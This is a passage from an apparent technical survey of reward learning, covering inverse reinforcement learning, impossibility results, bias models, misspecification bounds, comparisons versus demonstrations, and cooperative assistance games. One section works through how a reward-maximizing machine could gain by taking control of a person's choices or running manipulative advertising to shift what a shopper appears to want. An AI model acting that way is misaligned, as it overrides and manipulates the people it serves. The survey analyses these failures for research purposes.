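The right side is the gap between the best and the worst anyone could do under R. Whatever the machine does, it loses at least half of this gap under either R or −R. A chess assistant that can't tell whether the player wants to win or lose can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin to decide whether to help or sabotage her.

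### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity, measured formally, doesn't favour the explanation that the player wants to win and makes mistakes over the explanation that she wants to lose and gets it backwards, although the second sounds more contrived.

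They measure complexity by the length, K, of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can also generate it, by running the planner on the reward. A program for the pair is therefore at most a few lines shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But a few extra lines also turn a program for the behaviour into a planner that ignores the reward and always behaves that way. If p_π is this planner and 0 is a reward of zero everywhere, then for every pair that fits the behaviour,

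$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where c is a small constant. The same is true of the perfect and the perverse planner in the table. Turning "wants to win" into "wants to lose and gets it backwards" takes only two changes of sign, so these explanations are about equally complex too.

The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible explanation, making that explanation the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like changing a sign take little code, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

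They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the others. A full account of a person's planning has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment they cite, people were willing to pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account must also specify which behaviour counts as a mistake, but people disagree about this, and some change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.

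The case against simplicity holds even without this conjecture, because if the sensible explanation were the shortest, the others would still be only a few lines longer. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours the wrong explanations. A common way to apply simplicity is to halve an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of program, so one that needs 100 more bits starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable.

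Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the complexity of the reward favours the explanation that the player has no goal, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the explanation that she wants exactly the moves she makes. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex rules out both of these bad explanations, but a machine could still use one for half of all positions and the other for the rest.

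### One assumption about the player

People who watch the game still agree that she wanted to win. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about each other that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they specify what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake.

A small calculation shows how much one such assumption can affect the inferred goal. Suppose the player chooses between a good and a bad move ten times and picks the good one eight times. The machine initially assigns equal probability to two goals, winning and losing. It also allows for two planners, a competent one that picks the better move for her goal 80% of the time and a perverse one that does so only 20% of the time. If it treats both planners as equally likely at the start, the probability that she wants to win stays at 50%, however many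 moves it observes. If it starts out 99% sure that she is competent, these ten moves raise that probability from 50% to about 99%.

More moves can't raise the machine's confidence in the player's goal above 99%, because the remaining doubt is about the planner. The machine can therefore still infer goals despite the theorem, but it can never be more certain of the player's goal than it initially was of her competence. This hardly matters for chess players in a tournament. It matters more when people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they might about someone who keeps working long hours but says he would like to see more of his family.

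The same argument applies to what he says, because speaking is also behaviour. Programming a machine to treat his statements as true assumes that people usually know their goals and describe them honestly.

Looking inside the person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls, although her opponent Bob has been betting confidently. She may want Bob's money and judge her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge by his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the names in the code mean what they seem to mean. With a human brain, someone would first have to work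 out what each pattern of activity represents.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 study of comparisons in Atari games, reached a similar difficulty from a practical direction. The "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of everything that person would do after any possible series of experiences. The problem is easy only in that it removes the usual limits on data and computation, and Christiano considers it wide open.

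He points out that better prediction doesn't solve the problem. A machine with a perfect model of the chess player can play exactly as she does, but it will lose the same games. To do better on her behalf, it must distinguish her mistakes from her good moves, so he writes that the model of her errors "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

All five explanations of the chess player predict equally well, so we can't choose between them by checking their predictions against data, the usual way to improve a model. A scientific theory of what the brain is for might not help us choose either. Christiano suggests that a principled answer to what the brain is optimizing would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not the goal we want machines to pursue for us.

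He accepts that IRL works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is nearly right. The route predictions in Pittsburgh and on Google Maps support this. He doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company, but this is a judgement, and he offers no experiment to show where simple error models begin to fail.

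### Learning a person's biases from data

One response is to learn the planner instead of assuming it. Shah and co-authors tried this in 2019 by training a neural network to act as the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an early version of the work, describe two assumptions that make it possible. One is that people are close to noisily rational, so the network starts as a noisily rational planner and adapts to fit their behaviour. The other is that the goal is already known in some examples, so the machine can first learn the planner from those by supervised learning. For instance, we could tell chess players to win, offer a prize for winning, and study their mistakes.

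Neither version contradicts the impossibility result, because both add an assumption about people. The chess example assumes that the players are trying to win the prize. The results were also mixed. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and co-authors concluded that learning the planner and the reward in separate steps poses significant practical challenges.

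The alternative is to build known biases into the model by hand. Psychologists have found, for example, that people are especially impatient about short delays, and that they often avoid risks even when the average result would be good. Researchers have adapted IRL to account for both biases.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such models help. Testing them on real people is difficult because the experimenter would need to know each person's true reward, and could find it only by making assumptions about that person's biases. They therefore simulated people with known rewards and known biases. They created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation for the value of a state:

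- A short-sighted person gives too little weight to later rewards.
- An optimist overestimates the probability of good outcomes.
- A person with an illusion of control misjudges how much chance affects what happens.
- A person with "prospect bias" weighs losses differently from gains and becomes less sensitive as the amounts grow.

The main test used 20 random tasks, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The machine calculated the exact probability of each reward from up to 30 observed steps, so approximation error could not affect the results.

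When the machine treated a biased person as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, suppose the person in the living room with the pale rug has a rug penalty of 2 but can't see the rug in the evening, and walks straight across it three evenings in a row. The machine initially assigns equal probability to penalties of 2 and 0.5, and uses the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. After the third walk, it gives the true penalty a probability of about 1%, compared with 50% if it had ignored the walks.

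With the correct model of the bias, the machine often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. For a machine with the correct model, the average error (measured by log loss) is

$$H(\theta) - I(\theta;\xi)$$

where H(θ) is the uncertainty about the reward θ at the start, and I(θ; ξ) is how much the behaviour ξ reveals about it. Rational behaviour reveals little if the same action is best under many rewards. In one of their driving scenes, a driver who plans ahead behaves in the same way whether she cares a lot or a little about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot starts to overtake on the right, while one who cares less merges and stays in her lane. The short-sighted driver drives worse but reveals more about her goal.

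Every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the machine learned more than it did from rational behaviour. However, Chan and colleagues compared the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The machine was also given the exact type and strength of the bias. A more encouraging result for practical use is that a machine given the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

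### How wrong can the model of the person be?

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a disastrous one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen, depending on how the person's behaviour differs from the model.

In tasks with continuous actions, a small error in the machine's model of a person can cause a large error in the reward it infers. For any set of demonstrations, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose policy is as close as we like to the machine's model in every state, and whose most likely actions are the demonstrated ones, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest error possible.

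The construction changes the person's policy only at the exact actions the machine observed. Suppose a driver turned the wheel by 3.172 degrees. The imaginary driver has a very different reward and a narrow spike of probability at exactly that angle. The spike is too thin to change the policy much overall, but the machine's only observation falls on it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since a real driver who often turns the wheel by 3.172 degrees will also often turn it by 3.171.

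In the good case, the error has a limit:

$$E\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert_2^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right]$$

Here θ* is the true reward and θ̃ is the inferred one. The right-hand side contains the KL divergence between the person's policy π* and the machine's model π̃, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving this divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward, so better models are worth working on.

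The limit requires both policies to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. The constant c measures how strongly the probability of a choice responds to the reward. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments. In grid tasks and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, including when the bias was derived from real players.

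The limit is less useful when c is small. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with β = 1 and the difference in reward as the only unknown, c can be no larger than p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. If the person chooses each option half the time, c is at most 0.25 and the factor 2/c is at least 8. If they choose the same option 99% of the time, c is at most about 0.01 and the factor is at least about 200. The guarantee is weakest if the person may have strong preferences, because almost identical behaviour can then come from quite different rewards.

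Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more pessimistically that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two papers measure error. Suppose the true reward for reaching the door is 0.001 and the machine infers −0.001. This error is tiny by the measure that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan use, but it changes the best policy from going to the door to staying away from it. Skalse and Abate's measure depends on how a reward ranks policies and not on its overall scale, so by their measure this is the largest possible error.

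They also prove that a wrong discount factor can cause a large error, however small the difference. Potential shaping helps to explain why. Suppose a person uses a discount factor of 0.90 and the machine assumes 0.91. Adding 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the person's reward doesn't change their behaviour, so the machine infers the same reward with or without this addition. But we can write the addition as

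$$0.90\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.91\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] - 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets doesn't change the best behaviour for a machine that uses a discount factor of 0.91, but the last part does. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the last part is a penalty of 10 for entering that state, as large as the reward for reaching the door in the living room. So the best behaviour under the machine's discount factor differs between the two rewards, and the machine must be wrong about at least one of them.

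A similar result holds if the machine is slightly wrong about what the person's actions do. Both results concern the worst reward a person could have, so we can't use them to estimate the error for a typical person. But an impatient person can also mislead the machine in an ordinary case. In the living room, someone with a discount factor of 0.9 crosses the rug only if the penalty is below 0.81, while someone with a discount factor of 0.7 crosses it if the penalty is below 1.47. A person with a factor of 0.7 and a penalty of 1.2 will therefore cross, and a machine that assumes a factor of 0.9 will wrongly infer that the penalty is below 0.81.

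Some errors in the machine's model of people are harmless. If people are Boltzmann-rational and the machine has the wrong β, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality will also infer a reward with the right best policies when people's choices don't follow the formula, as long as in every state they try every action sometimes and choose the best one more often than any other. The chess player satisfies this condition if she blunders at random. If she usually captures the pawn in that position, she breaks it, and the machine can't identify the capture as a mistake.

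### Do comparisons avoid the problem?

We could instead show the chess player two finished games and ask which she would rather have played. She'll choose the win, even if she could never have found the winning moves. Comparisons therefore avoid mistakes in planning and execution. Ranking poor demonstrations has the same advantage.

The planner-reward argument still applies in full, because an answer is also an action. Someone who picks the first game may prefer it and answer honestly, prefer the second and answer perversely, or press the same key every time. Christiano and colleagues ruled out the perverse explanation by assuming, in the formula they used to train reward models, that people usually pick the option they prefer. This is a normative assumption too, though a fairly safe one when the question is simple and the person has no reason to mislead.

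Systematic errors also affect answers, as they did when annotators favoured every hit in Pong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Collecting more answers to questions in the same order wouldn't remove that effect.

Some of the other problems are milder when learning from comparisons. The construction with the spike at 3.172 degrees needs continuous actions, and a comparison usually has only two answers. Comparisons also remove the need to guess which alternatives the person considered. Skalse and Abate cite research by Freedman and co-authors that found a wrong guess can sometimes be catastrophic.

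### Why a machine shouldn't want coffee

So far we have assumed that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from them can also choose actions that make their goal clearer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a person and a robot.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" starts with a problem in the basic idea of IRL. If a robot infers from a person's morning behaviour that the person wants coffee, and adopts this reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. In the paper's game, the robot's reward is instead the person's reward, so the robot is rewarded when the person has coffee, whichever of them makes it.

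The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that ordinary IRL assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible, and this can be a poor way to teach it. Someone who makes coffee perfectly never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has been on the hotplate too long. A good teacher would explain these things, and the learner should also ask questions, such as what the buttons do.

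In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, the person and the robot both see the state s and choose actions a^H and a^R. They then receive the same reward:

$$R(s, a^{H}, a^{R};\, \theta)$$

Only the person knows θ, which describes what they want. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Neither player gets a separate reward for teaching or learning, but the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because the robot can help more once it knows what the person wants.

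Games in which two players have different information are usually extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this one is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker, whose hidden state combines the state of the world with θ. With 25 squares and 64 possible rewards, for example, there are 1,600 hidden states. They also prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its beliefs about θ, so it doesn't need to remember the rest of the history.

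The problem is still difficult because, at each step, the single decision-maker has to choose what the person would do for every possible θ. With three actions and 64 possible rewards, there are 3⁶⁴ such plans, or about 3 × 10³⁰. The solution also assumes that the person and the robot have agreed on how to play, which a new user and a household robot won't have done.

### When an expert should make the second-best choice

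A small example shows why the best teaching can differ from expert behaviour. A person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. If the person ignores the robot, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that they prefer staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that they like both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

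Making one of each leads to a total of 51 for any θ, while making two paperclips leads to 92θ. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. An expert who ignores the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The person does better by teaching even though the robot runs ordinary IRL and assumes that it is watching an expert.

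Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated grid with several areas of high and low reward. In the first half of each run, a simulated person moved the robot around the grid. The robot used maximum entropy IRL to infer the reward, and moved by itself in the second half. An "expert" went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, which taught the robot where that square was and little else. A "teacher" chose a path τ that maximized

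$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward collected on the path. The second penalizes the difference between the path's feature totals, φ(τ), and the totals φ_θ that the robot would expect from someone with reward θ. The number η sets the balance between the two terms. In an example with two areas of high reward, the teacher visited both.

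They ran each test with 500 random rewards. The table gives the average results, and lower numbers are better.

| Measure | 3 features: expert | 3 features: teacher | 10 features: expert | 10 features: teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value lost by the robot | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted behaviour (KL divergence) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared error in the inferred reward | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

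With three features, teaching almost eliminated the robot's loss and made its estimate of the reward much more accurate. With ten features, the loss fell by 73%, but the error in the estimate fell by only 13%. The robot had learned what it needed for this grid but not most of the reward, so the remaining error could matter more on a different grid.

The simulated teacher also knew exactly how the robot learned and could calculate the best path to demonstrate. Real people have to guess, and may emphasize things that the robot doesn't notice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to start teaching of their own accord, so designers should not assume that demonstrations show the best way to do a task. But the experiment had no human participants, so it did not test how well people teach.

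### Helping a person who makes mistakes

CIRL assumes that people are good at playing the cooperative game, not that they are experts at the task. A person who teaches badly can mislead the robot just as a biased demonstrator can, and the planner-reward argument also applies to teaching.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a machine is trying to maximize an irrational person's reward and can influence that person, it has a reason to take control from them, because it could choose better for them. The chess player's assistant would score highest by making every move for her. If she wants to win by her own efforts, the reward must include this, or the assistant will ignore it.

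A machine may also gain by changing what people appear to want. Suppose it is 99% sure of a shopper's ordinary reward function and can score 10 by serving it. It could instead use manipulative advertising to make her buy something she doesn't need. This would score only 9.5 under her ordinary reward function, but it would score 100 if she really does love the product, which has a 1% chance of being true. The expected score is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, so the machine runs the advertisement. This can happen even when the machine's probabilities are correct, as long as it considers a very unlikely reward function that is easy to satisfy.

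For years, researchers could solve such assistance games only in small settings. In 2025, Laidlaw and co-authors introduced AssistanceZero, which helps a person build structures in the video game Minecraft without being told what the person wants to build. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals are possible, too many to list. AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves. AssistanceZero adds a neural network that predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn reward, so it can plan while the goal is still uncertain.

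The assistant that planned around an uncertain goal helped more than assistants trained by imitation, and in a study with human players it also reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This is evidence that such planning can work in a complex task. However, the approach depends on predicting how people build, and the goal in this game is a finished structure that can be checked block by block.

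## What demonstrations and comparisons can each reveal

A person giving a demonstration chooses among all possible paths, while a person making a comparison chooses between only two. Jeon and colleagues model both choices, along with several other kinds of evidence, using the same Boltzmann-rational formula. We can then ask what a machine could learn from each kind of evidence with unlimited data, and what it learns from an hour of a person's time.

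### Treating evidence as a choice

The machine needs to know which options the person had and which behaviour each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call the link from option to behaviour the "grounding". In demonstrations and comparisons the options are already paths, so there is nothing to work out. Other evidence takes more thought:

| Evidence | What the person chose among | What the choice stands for |
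|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible path | The path itself |
| Comparison | The two paths shown | The path itself |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching the robot off | Switching off or doing nothing | Standing still from now on, or the rest of the plan |
| An instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any path that fits the words |
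| Reward or punishment | Reward or punishment | The robot's path, or the path the person expected |
| The state of a room | Every state it could be in | Any past behaviour that would have left it that way |

If a person switches off a robot that is heading for the rug, the robot can infer that they would rather it stayed where it stopped than finished its plan. It can also learn from what an instruction leaves out. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The person's choice of feedback is informative too. If they could have nudged the robot's arm but switched it off instead, a nudge probably wasn't enough.

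To combine n pieces of evidence, the machine multiplies their probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\big)}$$

Here ψᵢ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, and each piece of evidence has its own rationality parameter βᵢ. Multiplying assumes that the person's mistakes are independent. Someone who doesn't know that mud stains the rug will walk across it in muddy shoes and also approve of a recording of someone doing the same, and the machine will count one misunderstanding as two pieces of evidence.

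### From percentages to rewards

Suppose a person repeatedly compares three runs, A, B and C. They pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in reward:

$$\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1, \qquad \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2$$

The gap between B and C is therefore twice the gap between A and B. Both gaps are measured in units of 1/β, which depend on how consistent the person is. The model predicts that the person will pick A over C 95% of the time, which an experimenter can check.

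If the same person could perform any of the three runs and had the same β as when comparing them, they would demonstrate A 70.5% of the time, B 26.0% and C 3.5%. The ratios of these percentages give the same two gaps. But if the person's β is twice as large when judging as when performing, the gaps will look twice as large in the comparisons, and a machine that combines the two sources has to allow for this.

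A person who never makes mistakes reveals less. They always demonstrate A, which shows only that A is best. Their comparisons also show that B is better than C, but not how large the gaps are. The sizes of the gaps matter when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action leads to B for certain, and another leads to A or C with equal probability. If A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, the gamble averages 1.5, so the person should take B. If B is worth only 1, the ranking is the same but the person should gamble.

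Mistakes help measure the size of a gap only because the model assumes a precise relation between that size and how often people make mistakes, and people may not follow it. Large gaps are also hard to measure. If A were 5 units better than B, the person would pick B about once in 150 comparisons. There is a 51% chance that they would never pick B in 100 comparisons, and the data would then set no upper limit on the gap.

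### What stays ambiguous with unlimited data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged, so that no amount of that data can reveal them. Whether this matters depends on how the machine will use the reward. If every reward that fits the data leads to a policy that is optimal for the person, the machine can safely use any of them.

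One undetectable change to the reward is potential shaping, which adds a discounted difference in potential to each step. Another shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. In the earlier driving example, the safe route takes 12 minutes, while the drawbridge shortcut takes 5 or 30 with equal probability, or 17.5 on average. The driver has to choose before seeing the bridge, so the choice depends only on this average. A reward of −17.5 for either outcome therefore explains the driver's behaviour just as well as −5 for a lucky crossing and −30 for an unlucky one.

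Then the city repairs the bridge, and it is raised only one time in ten. The shortcut now averages 7.5 minutes, so the driver starts to use it. A machine that learned −17.5 for both outcomes stays on the safe route. Comparisons of recorded trips would have prevented this mistake, because the driver would usually prefer a lucky crossing to the safe trip, and the safe trip to an unlucky crossing.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result, which covers any kind of data that doesn't show how an action's reward is divided among its outcomes. Whatever expected rewards we assign to the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits all the old data and gives those actions exactly those expected rewards in the new environment. Fitting the old data therefore guarantees nothing about what the machine will do there.

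The table summarizes their theorems. The last-column entries for comparisons and total rewards follow from those theorems and the 1999 proof that potential shaping preserves optimal policies under any transition probabilities.

| Kind of data | What stays ambiguous | Enough to act well in the same environment? | In a changed one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, person always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best, and much of the reward in places the person never visits | Yes | No guarantee |
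| Demonstrations, person Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping; the division of an action's reward among its outcomes; unreachable steps | Yes | No guarantee |
| Exact total reward of each whole run | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start; unreachable steps | Yes | Yes, with the same discount factor and no newly reachable steps |
| Comparisons of whole runs, person Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point; unreachable steps | Yes | Yes, on the same conditions |
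| Comparisons of clips of any length, person Boltzmann-rational | Only the rewards of impossible steps | Yes | Yes, if no impossible step becomes possible |
| Comparisons of clips, person never mistaken | The overall scale and, in some tasks, the relative sizes of rewards | Not always | Not always |

The apparent advantage of comparisons in the table depends on the demanding conditions in the last column. In a room where every action has one certain outcome, any change in where an action leads allows a step that used to be impossible. Comparisons then guarantee nothing either, unless the designer adds an assumption, such as that the reward depends only on the square.

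The result for clips also relies on questions that nobody asks in practice, such as whether a single step is better than an empty clip. In the Atari and robot experiments, both clips in a pair had the same length, so adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both totals equally, and the constant can't be inferred from the answers. In a task that ends when the machine reaches the door, a wrong constant can teach it to delay getting there.

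The theorems also assume that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards inside it, but a person may instead judge it by what is likely to happen next. The annotators who favoured every hit in Pong were presumably judging the player's prospects, which depend on the environment. Comparisons made this way lose much of their theoretical advantage over demonstrations.

### Several environments, discount factors or experts

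Amin and Singh used several mazes to distinguish rewards that fit the same behaviour in a single maze. They also prove that an experimenter who can decide where every action leads can recover the reward as precisely as they like, apart from its scale and an added constant. With 100 squares, the experimenter first pairs them up and lets the person either stay in a square for ever or move to its partner for ever. Each choice eliminates one square of the pair, so about seven experiments find the best square and another seven find the worst. Then, in every other square, the person can stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability α and to the best one otherwise. Repeatedly halving the range of possible α finds the point where the person is indifferent, which gives the square's value on a scale from worst to best. Six or seven more experiments reduce the error to below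 1% of that scale, making about 20 in total.

Demonstrations that involve gambles reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards, even if the person never makes a mistake. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons also reveal the relative sizes of the rewards if the person ranks gambles over runs and not just the runs themselves. Amin and Singh acknowledge that no real experimenter can change a person's world to set up such gambles, so their maze tests allowed changes only to the walls.

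If the person is not always optimal, two environments can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study someone whose choices follow the maximum causal entropy model with a known β. Writing λ for 1/β, they prove that every reward that fits the policy π has the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\, v(s')$$

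where v can be any function of the state. For 25 squares and four actions there are 100 rewards to find. The policy supplies three independent numbers per square, or 75, which leaves the 25 values of v open.

Behaviour mixes the reward of an action with the value of what follows it. Suppose a person with β = 1 can rest, which is worth 0, or do a chore that is worth −1 now and earns 2 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chore is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, so the person does it 69% of the time. An observer can't rule out that the chore itself is worth 0.8 and earns nothing later. But a less patient person with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5 does the chore only 50% of the time. If y is the immediate reward and z the later one, the two people's behaviour gives y + 0.9z = 0.8 and y + 0.5z = 0, so z = 2 and y = −1.

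Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, determine the whole reward up to a constant if the two conditions differ enough in their effects. They also warn that nearly identical conditions make the estimated reward unstable. With 1,000 observed choices from each person, the standard error of z is about 0.23 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but almost 10 for 0.90 and 0.89. In practice, it is easier to change the environment, for instance by paying for the chore only half the time, than to find two people who want the same things but differ in patience by a known amount.

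Watching less skilled people can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds demonstrators who fall short of the best performance by no more than a known amount. In the original living room, the expert's detour shows that the rug penalty is at least 0.81. Suppose a second person walks straight across the rug, and we know that this loses them at most 2 points of value. The penalty is then at most about 2.11. A second person who also took the detour would tell us nothing more about the penalty, and neither would someone whose performance might be arbitrarily bad. The most useful extra demonstrator acts differently from the expert but does nearly as well.

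Poiani and colleagues suggest racing teams as an application, since they employ drivers of different skill levels. However, the method needs a limit on how far the weaker drivers fall short, measured in the unknown reward. Lap times could supply that limit only if we already know roughly how much a second changes the reward.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity only if each rules out something that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues find that, within a single environment, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities. Their theorems assume unlimited data, so combining demonstrations with comparisons may still help when only a few questions can be asked. The order in which the two are collected then matters a lot.

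Jeon and colleagues tested this on eight 25-by-25 grids, four for learning and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of each square's red, green and blue values. In each of ten rounds, the program could request a demonstration between a given start and goal or a comparison of two paths. It chose the query expected to rule out the most rewards. They repeated this for 50 true rewards and measured how much value a planner lost on the test grids by using the remaining rewards.

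Demonstrations ruled out many rewards in the first few rounds but few after that. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually ruled out more. With both available, the program lost less value than with demonstrations alone and needed fewer rounds than with comparisons alone. It generally requested demonstrations early and comparisons later.

In the living room, a demonstration of the detour shows that the penalty is above 0.81, and repeating it adds nothing if the person is always optimal. A comparison can include walks that nobody would take. Suppose we ask the person to choose between the straight walk and an eight-move walk round the rug. If their penalty is 2, they prefer the eight-move walk, which shows that the penalty is above 1.47. They would prefer the straight walk to a 12-move walk round the rug, which shows that the penalty is below 2.43. No demonstration in this room could narrow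 the penalty to that range.

The experiment's simulated people never made mistakes, and it counted each demonstration or comparison as one round. Both are important limitations, but the formalism can handle mistakes and queries that take different amounts of time. The program would choose the kind of query with the greatest expected information, which can be weighed against the human time it requires. For example, suppose the penalty is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5 and the person has β = 1. Asking them to compare the detour with the straight walk yields only about 0.19 of the one bit needed to determine the penalty. A demonstration that yields twice as much information but takes five times as long would be a worse choice.

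Robotics researchers had already chosen the same order themselves. In 2019, Palan and colleagues learned rewards for robot motion from human demonstrations, then refined them with comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues did much the same for Atari games. Bıyık and colleagues returned to the problem of combining the two sources in a 2022 robotics paper. The simulation by Jeon and colleagues supports this order, but doesn't show how much effort the order saves real users.

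Jeon and colleagues also give an example that combines kinds of feedback other than demonstrations. A robot arm must move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A designer writes a reward that produces the right motion in two training scenes. Many other rewards produce the same motion in those scenes, but some of them bring the arm too close to the person or the table in two new scenes. The designer then improves one of the robot's motions and answers one comparison. All the rewards consistent with this feedback produce the correct motion in all four scenes. Because the example was constructed with a known true reward, it shows that the kinds of feedback can complement each other, but not how often they do.

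### What people can perform and what they can judge

The closest we have to a measurement of how demonstrations trade off against comparisons comes from the Atari games, where adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. As a rough upper limit, 750 comparisons an hour convey at most 750 bits, since each has two possible answers. If 5–10% of the answers are wrong at random, the limit falls to between about 400 and 535 bits. A demonstrator playing at 15 frames a second makes 54,000 choices in the same hour, but most are obvious or repeat the one before, so the number of choices is a poor measure of how much information they provide.

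The task often determines whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative. People could judge the simulated robot's backflip but not perform it. Q\*bert may be the opposite case, since an expert can play it well but short clips of it are hard to judge. Comparisons can also miss local knowledge. The drivers in Nottingham knew the gate was open, but someone comparing two routes on the map would probably have believed the map and chosen the long detour.

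Demonstrations reveal least about situations that an expert avoids. Theorems by Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal person's behaviour reveals almost nothing about rewards in states they never visit, except that going there must not be worthwhile. For example, a recording of a careful driver doesn't show how to choose between hitting a fence and hitting a parked car. With comparisons, a person can safely judge such situations in a simulator. But somebody has to think of simulating them, or the learner has to reach them by itself, which a learner without demonstrations never did in Montezuma's Revenge.

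Corrections and off switches have an advantage here, because people use them when a robot is already doing something they didn't foresee. But a person has to be watching, and the robot learns about a dangerous situation only after entering it.

### Acting when several rewards still fit

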